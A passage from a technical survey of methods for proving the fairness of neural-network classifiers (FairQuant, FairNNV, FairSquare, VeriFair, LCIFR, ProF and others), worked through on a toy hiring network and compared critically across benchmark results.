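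In the part with scores of 4 and 5, both groups' outputs are certainly positive. This certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. The part with scores of 1 to 3 remains undecided. Splitting off a score of 3 certifies another six pairs, or 20%. Kim and colleagues' worked example stops there, with scores of 1 and 2 still open. We can finish the job by cutting the years of experience at convenient points:

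| Score | Years of experience | Bounds for women | Bounds for men | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 0–5 | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.00 to 2.36 | fair | 12 |
| 3 | 0–5 | 1.00 to 1.62 | 0.40 to 1.20 | fair | 6 |
| 2 | 0–3 | 0.72 to 1.07 | 0.12 to 0.60 | fair | 4 |
| 2 | 4–5 | 0.40 to 0.56 | −0.20 to −0.04 | unfair | 2 |
| 1 | 4–5 | −0.20 to −0.04 | −0.80 to −0.64 | fair | 2 |
| 1 | 1–3 | 0.12 to 0.44 | −0.48 to −0.16 | unfair | 3 |
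| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | undecided | 1 |

FairQuant certifies 24 of the 30 pairs as fair, or 80%, which is the true share. It proves 5 pairs unfair. The last pair is also unfair, but FairQuant's rule requires a rejected group's outputs to be strictly below 0, and the man's output is exactly 0. FairQuant therefore leaves the pair undecided and does not wrongly certify it as fair.

Bounding the groups separately means each step takes little computation, but it discards the link between a woman and the man with the same record. FairQuant can certify a region only if everyone in it gets the same decision. Setting the hiring network's weights for sex to zero would make it perfectly fair, and the weights alone would prove this. But if score and experience could take any real value, FairQuant would never certify the regions that contain both accepted and rejected applicants, however finely it split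 them. A certified share below 100% is therefore not in itself evidence of discrimination.

### The comparison on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven new ones trained on COMPAS, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 and Fairify in 20. FairQuant always finished in time, often within seconds. The share it certified ranged from 19.12% to 99.80%. Some examples:

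| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5 (Adult) | 13 | 128 | 0% | 19.12% | 4 minutes |
| AC-4 (Adult) | 13 | 200 | 0% | 24.79% | 8 minutes |
| AC-9 (Adult) | 13 | 12 | 0.64% | 91.13% | 3.5 seconds |
| GC-3 (German Credit) | 20 | 9 | 2.98% | 58.44% | 6.8 seconds |
| GC-5 (German Credit) | 20 | 124 | 0% | 99.80% | 1.2 seconds |
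| compas-7 (COMPAS) | 6 | 10,000 | 0% (out of memory) | 97.59% | 101 seconds |

The certified shares are not quite comparable, because Fairify was not designed to measure them. It moves on as soon as it finds one unfair pair in a region, leaving the whole region uncertified. The differences in speed and in the number of networks with a counterexample are stronger evidence for FairQuant. Kim and colleagues did not compare it with DeepGemini, which does split its regions.

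FairQuant proved 0% of the domain unfair for each of Fairify's 25 networks, although it found as many as 71,012 counterexamples in a single network. After halving a region 15 times, FairQuant tries up to ten random pairs, and if one is unfair, it stops splitting and leaves the region undecided. For AC-5, we therefore know that at least 19.12% of the domain is fair and that unfair pairs exist, but not how much of the remaining 80.87% is unfair. FairQuant decided every region for the COMPAS networks, so their fair and unfair percentages are exact.

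The result for the network with 10,000 neurons shows that computing bounds for a large network is feasible, but not that FairQuant can handle many features. FairQuant halves a region at most 20 times, which allows an average of four cuts per feature for the five unprotected inputs of the COMPAS networks, but fewer than two for the twelve of the Adult networks. It took almost five times as long on AC-4 as on compas-7, which has fifty times as many neurons, and left three quarters of AC-4's domain undecided. The number of inputs isn't the only factor, since FairQuant did far better on AC-9, which has as many inputs as AC-4. But a lender that describes its applicants by hundreds of features can't infer much from a result for a network with six.

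The highest share should also be read with caution. GC-5 is 69.33% accurate on the German Credit data, where 70% of the applicants are good risks. A network that approved everyone would be about as accurate and would be perfectly fair by the strict form. Khedr and Shoukry report how often their networks give a favourable decision because a network can score well on fairness by treating nearly everyone alike.

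Kim and colleagues also tried the robustness verifier α,β-CROWN on a merged network containing two copies of the original. It found counterexamples within seconds and then stopped, without showing what share of inputs they affected. Kim and colleagues conclude that the verifier is not effective for certifying fairness. The problem seems to be more the use of a single query than the verifier itself, since DeepGemini obtains such a share by calling a standard verifier repeatedly on smaller regions.

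Testing may be enough for someone who only wants counterexamples. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that uses concolic execution. This technique runs a program on an actual input and records the conditions that determined its path, such as which ReLUs were active. A solver then looks for inputs that would take a different path, which explores the network's behaviour more systematically than random sampling. Any unfair pair it finds proves the network unfair. If the search ends early without finding one, it has proved nothing, whereas any regions FairQuant has certified before stopping remain certified.

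### Only the confident decisions

With a tolerance on numerical features, a network can fail merely because nearly identical people fall on opposite sides of its decision boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid the problem by ignoring decisions about which the network is unsure. They require, for every pair of similar people x and x′ with different protected attributes:

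if conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Here conf(x) is the probability the network assigns to its chosen class, and κ is a threshold set by the user. The confidence is close to 0.5 near the boundary between two classes, so pairs there no longer count as violations.

A sigmoid converts the hiring network's output into a confidence. The most confident decision in the six unfair pairs is to accept the woman with a score of 2 and four years of experience. Her output of 0.56 corresponds to a confidence of 0.636, so the network satisfies the condition for κ = 0.64. However, only 41 of the 60 applicants have a confidence above 0.64, and the other 19 include all 12 people in the unfair pairs.

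Athavale and colleagues built their method on Marabou, the same SMT-based verifier that DeepGemini uses. Marabou can't handle the function that produces the probabilities, so they approximate it with 35 straight segments. They prove how large the error can be and lower the confidence threshold by that amount to keep the result sound. For two classes the error is at most 0.01, so guaranteeing fairness above a confidence of 0.999 requires checking the approximate network down to 0.989.

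The team tested networks with up to 50 neurons. One, trained on German Credit, passed at κ = 0.5 for both sex and age, and each proof took about 11 seconds. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so this is very nearly a proof for the whole domain. In a separate robustness test, the team found similar applicants whom the network put in different classes, so it doesn't simply approve everyone. But its accuracy of 71% is hardly better than approving everyone would achieve.

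The COMPAS network did worse. With sex as the protected attribute, there were counterexamples at every confidence level. With ethnicity, there was still a counterexample at 0.99, and the verifier proved the network fair only at 0.999, after 171 minutes. These results cast doubt on the method's assumption that unfair treatment occurs mostly in borderline cases, because the network was almost certain about some people whose classification would have changed with their ethnicity.

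### Certified volume is not certified people

FairQuant's percentages measure the volume of the input domain, so all combinations of features count equally, although in any real population some are far more common than others. The domain of the German Credit networks contains more than 435 trillion possible individuals, while the data set describes 1,000 people. Many of the possible individuals are unlikely or don't exist. One of Fairify's counterexamples on the Adult data is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and, according to Biswas and Rajan, differ only in race. The Adult data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only a person's sex can produce a combination that hardly ever occurs in the census.

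A certified share therefore doesn't limit the share of actual applicants the network treats unfairly. The hiring network is certified fair on 80% of its domain, regardless of who applies. It would treat all applicants fairly if they all had scores of 3 or more, but none of them fairly if they all had a score of 1 and at most three years of experience.

Kim and colleagues note that one could easily weight the regions by a non-uniform population. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires weights that reflect how features occur together. Knowing how common each age and each income is isn't enough to work out how many young people have high incomes. The weighted share is also only as accurate as this model of the population, which can become wrong when the mix of applicants changes.

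For the strict form, a bank can check its past applicants one by one without a verifier. A certified region also guarantees fairness for future applicants who fall inside it. Xie and colleagues suggest that banks could require a fairness score above 95%. A network could meet that requirement and still be unfair to most of a bank's customers, if most of them fell in the remaining 5% of the domain.

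## How can fairness be proved for one person, for a group or for a population?

A global proof of fairness has to cover even people who don't exist. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. A bank might instead settle for a guarantee about one applicant, about the acceptance rates of women and men, or about the average applicant in a population like its past customers. Guarantees about rates and averages depend on assumptions about who applies, which a verifier can't check.

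### One applicant at a time

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) checks the people in a data set individually. For each person, the tool switches the protected attribute, lets the numerical features vary by up to ε, and computes every output the network can produce for the resulting inputs. It certifies the person if all of these outputs lead to the decision that person originally received.

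The tool stores a set of inputs as a star set. This consists of a centre c and some directions v1 to vm, which are multiplied by adjustable numbers α1 to αm and added to the centre:

x = c + α1v1 + … + αmvm, with Pα ≤ q

The inequalities Pα ≤ q limit the adjustable numbers α. A linear layer changes only the centre and the directions. If a ReLU can be either active or inactive, the tool splits the star in two and continues with both parts. The final set of outputs is exact, but the number of stars can double with each such ReLU. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the tool's documentation, suggests using approximate sets for larger networks, though these can leave more cases undecided.

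Take a woman with a score of 3 and five years of experience, whom the hiring network accepts. We switch her sex and let her score vary by half a point and her experience by half a year, up to the limit of five years. This gives men with a score of 3 + α1 and 5 + α2 years of experience, where α1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and α2 between −0.5 and 0. Both hidden neurons are active for all of these men, so the star stays in one piece and the output is:

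o = 0.4 + 0.6α1 − 0.16α2

The output ranges from 0.1 to 0.78, so the network accepts every case and the woman gets her certificate. If her score could vary by a full point, the output could fall to −0.2 and she would not get the certificate.

The Verified Fairness score is the share of tested people whom the tool certifies, and anyone for whom it runs out of time counts as uncertified. Tumlin and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen people from each of three data sets. When only the protected attribute changed, the scores were 87% to 89% on Adult, 84% to 89% on bank marketing data and 74% to 77% on German Credit. They call this property counterfactual fairness, but it is the strict form rather than Kusner and colleagues' condition. Running the network twice per person would therefore be enough to check it.

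Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, report results from a newer version of the underlying verifier. They used two Adult networks, a small one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and a medium one with a single hidden layer of 50:

| Variation in other features (ε) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: certified | 89% | 87% | 84% | 81% | 69% | 50% | 22% |
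| Small: seconds | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 3.41 | 5.53 |
| Medium: certified | 87% | 86% | 84% | 82% | 71% | 50% | 27% |
| Medium: seconds | 0.72 | 2.64 | 5.76 | 10.10 | 21.75 | 39.73 | 98.70 |

The NNV3 paper gives these times per applicant, but the 2024 paper gives similar times, 0.62 and 0.56 seconds, as totals for 100 applicants. Both papers appear to use the same two networks, with the same scores at ε = 0, so the true time per applicant may be about a hundredth of the figure in the table.

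The fall from 89% to 22% mostly reflects how many people are close to the decision boundary. It isn't evidence of further discrimination by the small network, because anyone certified at ε = 0 would get the same decision with the other sex. If that person's certificate fails at ε = 0.10, either a change in some other feature altered the decision or the tool ran out of time.

A certificate for one applicant assumes nothing about the population, so it stays valid whoever else applies. Using the score to predict how many future applicants would pass does depend on the population. Even if future applicants come from the same population as the people in the data, 89 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 81% to 94%, at the 95% confidence level. The score may be a poor guide if the populations differ.

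Scores for individuals and statistics for groups can also move in opposite directions. In the 2024 study, Tumlin and colleagues retrained three Adult networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict people's sex from the first network's predictions, and training penalises the first network when the second is right. The ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions improved in all three networks, by 0.05 to 0.15, but the Verified Fairness scores generally fell. Tumlin and colleagues suspect that debiasing works for the observed people but not for the inputs around them. Equal rates also don't ensure that similar people get the same decision, which makes the result less surprising.

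### Bounding two acceptance rates

An American guideline on hiring, the 80% rule, says that the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the other group's rate. In the hiring network, men are the disadvantaged group, so the requirement is:

P(accepted | man) / P(accepted | woman) ≥ 0.8

To prove fairness for a population, we need a population model, which is a probability distribution over applicants' features. The simplest one makes all 30 combinations of score and experience equally likely for each sex.

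A verifier can settle the question without first working out the two rates exactly. It starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 for each rate, and divides the domain into boxes. If bound propagation shows that the network accepts everyone in a box, the verifier adds the box's probability to the lower limit. If the network rejects everyone in the box, the verifier subtracts the probability from the upper limit. The ratio then lies between two values:

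(men's lower limit) / (women's upper limit) ≤ ratio ≤ (men's upper limit) / (women's lower limit)

We can reuse the boxes from the FairQuant example and settle them in order:

| Boxes settled so far | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 3–5 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.67 |
| Also score 2 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.73 to 1.17 |
| Also score 1 with 1–5 years of experience | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.79 to 0.85 |
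| Everyone | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

After the third step, only the woman and the man with a score of 1 and no experience remain, and the threshold of 0.8 still lies between the limits. The network accepts her and rejects him, which brings the totals to 28 women and 22 men. The ratio is 22/28, or about 0.79, which is just below the threshold, so the network breaks the rule. If the network accepted him as well, the ratio would be 23/28, or about 0.82, and the network would pass.

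The man's output is exactly 0 on paper, but not necessarily on a computer, because binary arithmetic can't represent 0.2 or 0.7 exactly. If we evaluate the formulas as written in standard double precision, his output is about 5.6 × 10^−17, which is above 0, so the network accepts him and satisfies the rule. A correct proof about the formulas would instead show that the network violates the rule. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) present a tool that bounds probabilities in this way in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. They acknowledge that they don't account for rounding errors, but say an extension could.

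### From FairSquare to branch and bound

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, the first verifier for this kind of property, which was developed for several types of classifier. A short program describes the population by drawing random numbers and turning them into an applicant's features. FairSquare combines this program and the classifier into one logical formula. The random draws that lead to acceptance form a region, and the acceptance rate is the region's volume, weighted by how likely each point is.

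Weighted volumes are hard to compute for regions with slanted edges, but easy for boxes. Because the draws are independent, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its sides. FairSquare repeatedly uses an SMT solver to find a new box inside the region and adds its probability to the lower limit. It also finds boxes outside the region and subtracts their probabilities from the upper limit. No finite number of boxes fills a triangle exactly, so the limits may approach the true value without reaching it.

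Albarghouthi and colleagues combined 13 classifiers with three population models and required a ratio above 0.85. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems, proving the classifier fair in 21 and unfair in 11. The neural networks were tiny. FairSquare took between 22 seconds and nearly eight minutes on each problem for those with two inputs and one or two hidden neurons. It couldn't settle any of the three problems for a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons. After 15 minutes on the simplest population model, it had shown only that the ratio was between 0.03 and 675.

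Boetius and colleagues replace the slow solver calls with the bound propagation used in robustness verifiers. Their tool first works on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because settling these narrows the limits most. On the small networks from FairSquare's tests that both tools solved, the new tool took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. The new tool also solved four problems that FairSquare couldn't finish in 15 minutes.

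The researchers then built a harder test from US census records meant to replace the Adult dataset. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the tool took less than 30 minutes to check a network with seven input variables and ten hidden neurons. With eight variables, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it didn't finish within an hour.

The number of neurons mattered much less. With four input variables, a network of 10,000 neurons took about as long as a network of ten. Boetius and colleagues warn that the extra neurons did not improve the predictions, so the larger network's decision boundary may have been no more complicated. The result is still consistent with what was seen with FairQuant, that adding features can be harder to handle than adding neurons.

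One reason for the difficulty is that a single counterexample can't settle an acceptance rate. The verifier has to determine how much of the population falls on each side of the decision boundary, which makes the general problem at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The best robustness verifiers save time by splitting on the states of ReLUs, but this produces regions that aren't boxes, whose probabilities take a long time to compute.

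Boetius and colleagues prove that their method is sound and, under certain conditions, complete. One condition is that the ratio does not equal the threshold of 0.8. If it did, the limits could close in on 0.8 forever without showing whether the network passes. Requiring a slightly different ratio avoids the problem.

Justicia, which Ghosh, Basu and Meel presented in 2021, uses stochastic satisfiability instead. An ordinary satisfiability problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The stochastic version assigns probabilities to some variables, and the problem is to calculate how likely the formula is to be true. If the formula describes acceptance and the random variables describe an applicant, the result is an acceptance rate. The classifier must be expressed in logical form, which is much easier for a decision tree than for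 a neural network. Tumlin and colleagues also mention FVGM, a later tool by the same team that models how features depend on one another to make the assessment more accurate.

### Very probable instead of certain

Sampling can handle much larger networks if we accept a small chance of a wrong verdict. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, do this with a tool called VeriFair. It draws simulated women and men from the population model, runs the network on them and estimates the two acceptance rates. A concentration inequality then limits the probability that the estimates are far from the true rates. For n independent samples, a standard one is Hoeffding's inequality:

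P(|estimated rate − true rate| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Showing that the hiring network's ratio is below 0.8 requires both estimates to be within about 0.0074 of the true rates. Doing this with a total chance of error below 10^−10 takes about 222,000 samples of each sex. If the rule required a ratio of only 0.5, fewer than 400 of each would be enough to show that the network passes, because the estimates could be much rougher. The number of neurons doesn't appear in the inequality, so a larger network makes each run slower but doesn't increase the number of runs.

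The number of samples VeriFair needs can't be determined in advance. Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a number fixed beforehand, so the tool can't rely on it and stop once the estimates look good. Bastani and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that remains valid whenever the tool stops. Like the branch-and-bound method, VeriFair may run forever if the ratio is exactly at the threshold.

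VeriFair took 697 seconds on a test with networks of about 16 million parameters that classify hand-drawn sketches, with the chance of error set to 10^−10. The largest network in FairSquare's tests had 37 parameters. VeriFair runs the network without needing access to its weights, so an auditor could use it on a model that a company keeps secret.

An error probability of 10^−10 is small enough for most purposes, but it is not a proof. FairSquare's verdict follows from the weights and the population model, while VeriFair's also depends on the random samples it draws. Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable for high-risk applications.

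Sampling isn't always faster. Boetius and colleagues compared their branch-and-bound method with ε-ProVe, a sampling tool with probabilistic guarantees, on one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five input features. The true share of inputs that violated a safety property was 1.43%. After 65 seconds, ε-ProVe gave an upper limit of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence. Branch and bound gave a guaranteed upper limit of 2.92% after 10 seconds. Sampling has a clearer advantage when there are many features, because the number of boxes can become unmanageable.

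### When the population model is wrong

A fairness proof may not hold for the real population if its population model is wrong, even if the proof is exact or has a tiny probability of error. The decision trees in Albarghouthi and colleagues' tests never use a person's sex. FairSquare proved all of them fair under a model in which features are independent of one another. They had to be fair under that model because it gives women and men the same features on average. Several of the same trees were unfair under models that included correlations between features.

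An error in one number in the population model can also reverse the verdict. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, an employer makes an offer to anyone who attended one of the five top-ranked colleges or has more than five years of experience. In the population model, men have 15 years of experience on average and women have 10. If we assume that experience has a standard deviation of 5 years, and that college rank has an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, men receive offers 97.8% of the time and women 84.5%. The ratio is 0.86, which satisfies the 80% rule. If women actually had 8 years of experience on average, their rate would be 73.2% and the ratio would be 0.75, which violates the rule. A tool using the original model would still report that the employer passes.

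The hiring network's failure depends just as much on the assumed population. If only 10% of applicants have a score of 1, the others are spread evenly over scores 2 to 5, and experience remains uniform, the network accepts 96.7% of women and 82.5% of men. The ratio rises to 0.85, so the network now satisfies the rule, although its weights have not changed and it still treats the same six pairs unequally. A group certificate is therefore incomplete without its population model, and it may no longer hold when the mix of applicants changes.

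### Covering every population near the data

*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* proves a bound on average individual unfairness that holds for every population within a Wasserstein distance γ of the observed one. A bound on average individual unfairness doesn't limit the difference between two groups' acceptance rates.

For each observed person, the method calculates an upper limit on how much the network's output can differ between that person and anyone similar. The set of similar people may have an awkward shape, so the method encloses it in a box and propagates intervals through the network. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The box may include people who aren't similar, which can make the limit too high but never too low.

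The population can then shift. Each observed person i may move by a distance φ_i, as long as the moves stay within a shared budget:

(φ_1^p + … + φ_n^p) / n ≤ γ^p

With p = 1 and γ = 0.1, everyone could move by 0.1, or one person in ten could move by 1. The method enlarges each person's box by φ_i and looks for the moves that produce the highest average limit. It has to find the true maximum, because any other choice could understate the unfairness. The paper argues that the problem is quasi-convex, so known algorithms can get as close to the maximum as required.

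The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, far more than earlier global methods based on mixed-integer programming could handle. For a network that predicts income without seeing a person's sex, the certified average was 1.000, the largest possible difference between two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, so it provided no guarantee of fairness. A network trained to lower the bound achieved 0.042, but its accuracy was 72.5% instead of 82.0%. Even an average of 0.042 would allow the largest possible difference for about 4% of people.

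The certificate applies only if the real population is no further away than γ. To choose γ, the paper measured how far apart the populations of different US states are, as a company might if it had trained its network on Californians and wanted to use it elsewhere. The worst-case distance was 0.15 for employment data and 0.4 for health insurance data. A larger γ covers more populations but gives a weaker result. As γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2 for a small network, the gap between the upper and lower limits on unfairness grew to almost a factor of ten.

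The 1,000 people in the test are also only a sample. The bound holds with certainty for populations close to that sample, but extending it to the population they came from requires a statistical allowance. By the paper's formula, this allowance is about 0.043 at 95% confidence, which would roughly double the best result for income, from 0.042 to 0.085.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) bound a network's average error in any population that is close to the training data and in which favourable true outcomes are equally common in each group. They divide the data into subpopulations by protected attribute and true outcome. In the simpler version, only the sizes of the subpopulations can change. The overall error is then a weighted average of the subpopulations' errors, and the bound is its value under the worst permitted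 weights. For example, if a network misjudges 4% of women and 10% of men, and men make up at most 60% of applicants, its overall error rate can't exceed 7.6%. This bound fails if the men who apply next year are harder to judge than those in the data. A more general version also allows changes within subpopulations, but its bounds are looser. Both versions limit only overall error, so a network could satisfy the bound and still make most of its mistakes about one group.

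## Can a network be trained or repaired so that its fairness is proved?

Finding an unfair pair doesn't make a network fairer. The hiring network is easy to fix by hand, by setting its two weights for sex to zero. Repair is harder if similar people may also differ slightly in other features, or if the network must keep the accuracy it gained in training. Researchers have tried changing the training, repairing the weights afterwards and correcting decisions one at a time. Some of these methods prove much less about the final network than others.

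### Mapping similar people close together

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) splits the network into an encoder and a classifier. The encoder turns a person's features into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and the classifier makes the decision from that list. Training alternates between finding a similar person whose representation is far from the first person's and adjusting the encoder to bring the two representations closer.

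This doesn't work equally well for everyone, so their tool, LCIFR, checks each person x separately. With f for the encoder, a mixed-integer programme computes the largest difference in any one number of the representation:

ε = the largest |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ similar to x

The remaining step is an ordinary local robustness query, which checks whether the classifier makes the same decision for every representation within ε of f(x). If it does, everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x, so the robustness proof also proves fairness for that one person.

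Suppose we treat the hiring network's hidden layer as the encoder. A woman with a score of 3 and five years of experience has the representation (12, 1.4). The man with the same record has (12.5, 2.1), so ε is 0.7. The lowest output within 0.7 of her representation is 0.2 × 11.3 − 2.1 = 0.16, which certifies her. For a woman with a score of 2 and three years of experience, ε is again 0.7, but the lowest output is 0.2 × 6.9 − 1.5 = −0.12. The network accepts both her and the corresponding man, but she gets no certificate because the output is negative at (6.9, 1.5), which is neither person's representation.

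This design lets a regulator define who counts as similar, one organisation train the encoder, and others build classifiers without knowing the regulator's rule or seeing the original data. In a test on medical records, Ruoss and colleagues used one encoder for five prediction tasks that were not used to train it, and certified between 86.1% and 98.4% of people. They acknowledge that the approach fails if whoever trains the encoder ignores the rule.

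Under one rule in the main experiments, two people counted as similar even if they differed in certain categorical attributes and slightly in numerical ones. The certified share of people in the Adult test data rose from 47.5% with ordinary training to 97.6%. On Law School, a set of records used to predict who passes the bar exam, it rose only from 11.6% to 28.9%. A check took 0.02 to 1.23 seconds on average, depending on the data set. These shares are measurements, while each certificate is a proof about one person, so a new applicant would need a new check.

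In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to photographs, where no single input number represents an attribute such as skin colour. They define the set of similar images with a generative model, a network that produces images from short lists of numbers. They report that their method raised certified individual fairness by up to 90%. The certificate depends on how well the generative model captures what makes two people similar.

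### Penalising unfairness during training

Khedr and Shoukry add a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

(1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × upper limit on |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f is the predicted probability and λ sets the weight given to fairness. Bound propagation through the product network gives the upper limit. If this limit reached 0 by the end of training, it would prove the network fair without further verification.

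However, the limit applies to every pair of people, similar or not, so a limit of 0 would mean that the network gives everyone the same output. In the hiring network, the outputs for two applicants can differ by as much as 3.32, but those for a woman and a man with the same record differ by at most 0.6.

In practice, the proof comes from running the verifier after training, and the penalty makes the verifier more likely to succeed. For the strict form of fairness, the certified share of regions rose with the penalty from 1.77% to 97.86% on Adult and from 47.22% to 100% on COMPAS. The COMPAS result is a global proof for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

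A stronger penalty isn't always better. On German Credit, with small differences allowed in numerical features, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the certified share from 8.64% to 95.06% and reduced accuracy only from 74.33% to 73.00%. At λ = 0.05 the verifier certified every region, but accuracy fell to 66.33%, lower than approving everyone would achieve. On Law School, the penalty cut the share of favourable predictions from 21.51% to 9.10%, so some of the gain in fairness may have come from giving more people the same unfavourable prediction.

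### Starting from a fair network

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) starts with a network that a verifier has proved fair and tries to preserve its fairness at every training step. The weights start close to zero, which makes verification much easier. The verifier, Fairify, proved all six starting networks fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. These starting networks were of little practical use, and the one for COMPAS was right only 55.6% of the time.

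Training then uses randomised response, which deliberately falsifies some of the sensitive data. If the sensitive attribute has k possible values, the algorithm keeps a person's true value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other values at random. With two sexes and γ = 0, p is 0.5, so the sex used in training is no more informative than a coin toss. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the changes that different values would make to certain weights cancel out on average.

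They state that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair, but their main theorem supports less than that. It concerns a single update and concludes that the updated network is "expected" to be fair, provided random variation becomes negligible. For a finite number of samples n, they limit the probability that a change exceeds a threshold τ:

P(change > τ) ≤ σ² / (nτ²)

where σ² is the variance. More samples lower this limit but never bring it to zero, and training consists of many updates.

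The argument has two other gaps. It treats the network as linear around its current weights, which is accurate only for very small steps. It also assumes that people who differ only in the sensitive attribute start with identical outputs, while Fairify proves only that they get identical decisions. The hiring network makes the same decision for women and men with scores of 3 to 5, yet its outputs for them differ by up to 0.6. Further training could increase such a difference until the decisions differ.

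The proof therefore shows that the starting networks are fair, but not that the trained ones are. Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks by changing the sensitive attribute of each person in the test data. No decision changed in any of nine combinations of data set and attribute. This is encouraging, but it covers only the people tested. Zhang and Sun consider verification after training unnecessary and did not report any. The networks had 124 hidden neurons, a size that FairQuant has handled, so they could have attempted it.

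Their comparison may also understate how fair LCIFR is. They report that LCIFR treated only 51.10% of people in the Law School test data fairly, but Ruoss and colleagues give that figure as the share certified as treated fairly, and people without a certificate may still be treated fairly. The new method is clearly faster than LCIFR. It took 122 seconds to make a hundred passes through the Adult data, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds.

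### Repairing a trained network

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) present ProF, a tool for repairing existing networks, in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. ProF takes 100 people from the training data and changes the network so that each of them gets the same decision as everyone similar to them. It also uses up to 500 labelled examples to preserve accuracy.

For each of the 100 people, ProF first considers all similar people, meaning those who differ only in the protected attribute and, if the user allows it, slightly in other features. Bound propagation then gives an interval for each value in the last hidden layer across this group. The total width of these intervals limits how much the values of two similar people can differ in that layer.

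The second step narrows the intervals by gradient descent, the standard way of training a network in small steps. For 200 rounds, ProF adjusts every layer except the last to reduce the sum of two quantities:

average of (current width / original width) + classification loss

Intervals of width 0 would guarantee that similar people get the same decision. When both hidden neurons of the hiring network are active, the widths equal its weights for sex, 0.5 and 0.7. Narrowing the intervals would push those weights towards zero. Some width usually remains, so narrowing alone does not prove the network fair.

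Finally, ProF fixes the earlier layers and uses a mixed-integer programme to find the smallest sufficient change to the last layer. For each person i, it considers a lower limit L_i and an upper limit U_i on the outputs of everyone similar, and a switch d_i that is either 0 or 1:

L_i ≥ −K(1 − d_i) and U_i < K·d_i

K is a very large number. If d_i is 1, the first condition forces all these outputs to be at least 0, so the network accepts everyone in the group. If d_i is 0, the second condition forces the network to reject them all.

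This is difficult because the new weights multiply hidden values that are also unknown, and such a product isn't linear. Ma and colleagues avoid the product with duality, a standard technique that replaces the search for the worst hidden values with an equivalent problem in which the new weights appear only in linear conditions. The number of switches depends on the number of people, so a larger network doesn't add any.

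Suppose we apply only this last step to the applicants with a score of 2 and four years of experience. The hidden values h1 and h2 are 8.8 and 1.2 for the woman, whom the network accepts, and 9.3 and 1.9 for the man, whom it rejects. Raising the weight on h1 from 0.2 to 0.2044 lifts his output from −0.04 to just above 0, so the network accepts both. ProF can find such a small change because it uses symbolic bounds. Plain intervals would combine her h1 with his h2 and require raising the weight to 0.216, an increase almost four times as large.

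The new weight also happens to fix the pair with a score of 1 and no experience, but the other four unfair pairs remain. Similarly, ProF's proof covers only the 100 chosen people and everyone similar to them, so any benefit to others has to be measured.

Ma and colleagues repaired networks for nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. On average, 9.22% of the 100 people had originally faced discrimination, and the proof guarantees that none did afterwards. The other improvements are measurements:

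| People checked | Unfair before | Unfair after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data set | 10.56% | 0.43% | 95.93% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 93.16% |

The best competing method achieved reductions of 71.44% and 72.67%. ProF did worse than that method on race in the Adult data, where 1.48% of people still faced discrimination, compared with 0.64%. Programs that search for unfair cases still found them after the repair. For race on Adult, one program found 74% as many as before, so testing only on random inputs can make a repair look more effective than it is. A repair took 18 seconds on average.

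### Correcting one decision at a time

*FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) describes a tool that can correct a network's decisions without changing its weights. For each applicant, it returns the network's majority decision across all versions of that person with different protected attributes. All versions get the same decision, so the corrected system satisfies the strict form of fairness for every possible input, however unfair the original network is.

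The vote must handle ties consistently. With one woman and one man per record, the vote is tied for all six unfair pairs in the hiring network. Mohammadi and colleagues' definition would accept both applicants in a tie. But their printed algorithm reverses the original decision whenever at least half of the versions disagree with it, so applied literally, it would reject the woman and accept the man.

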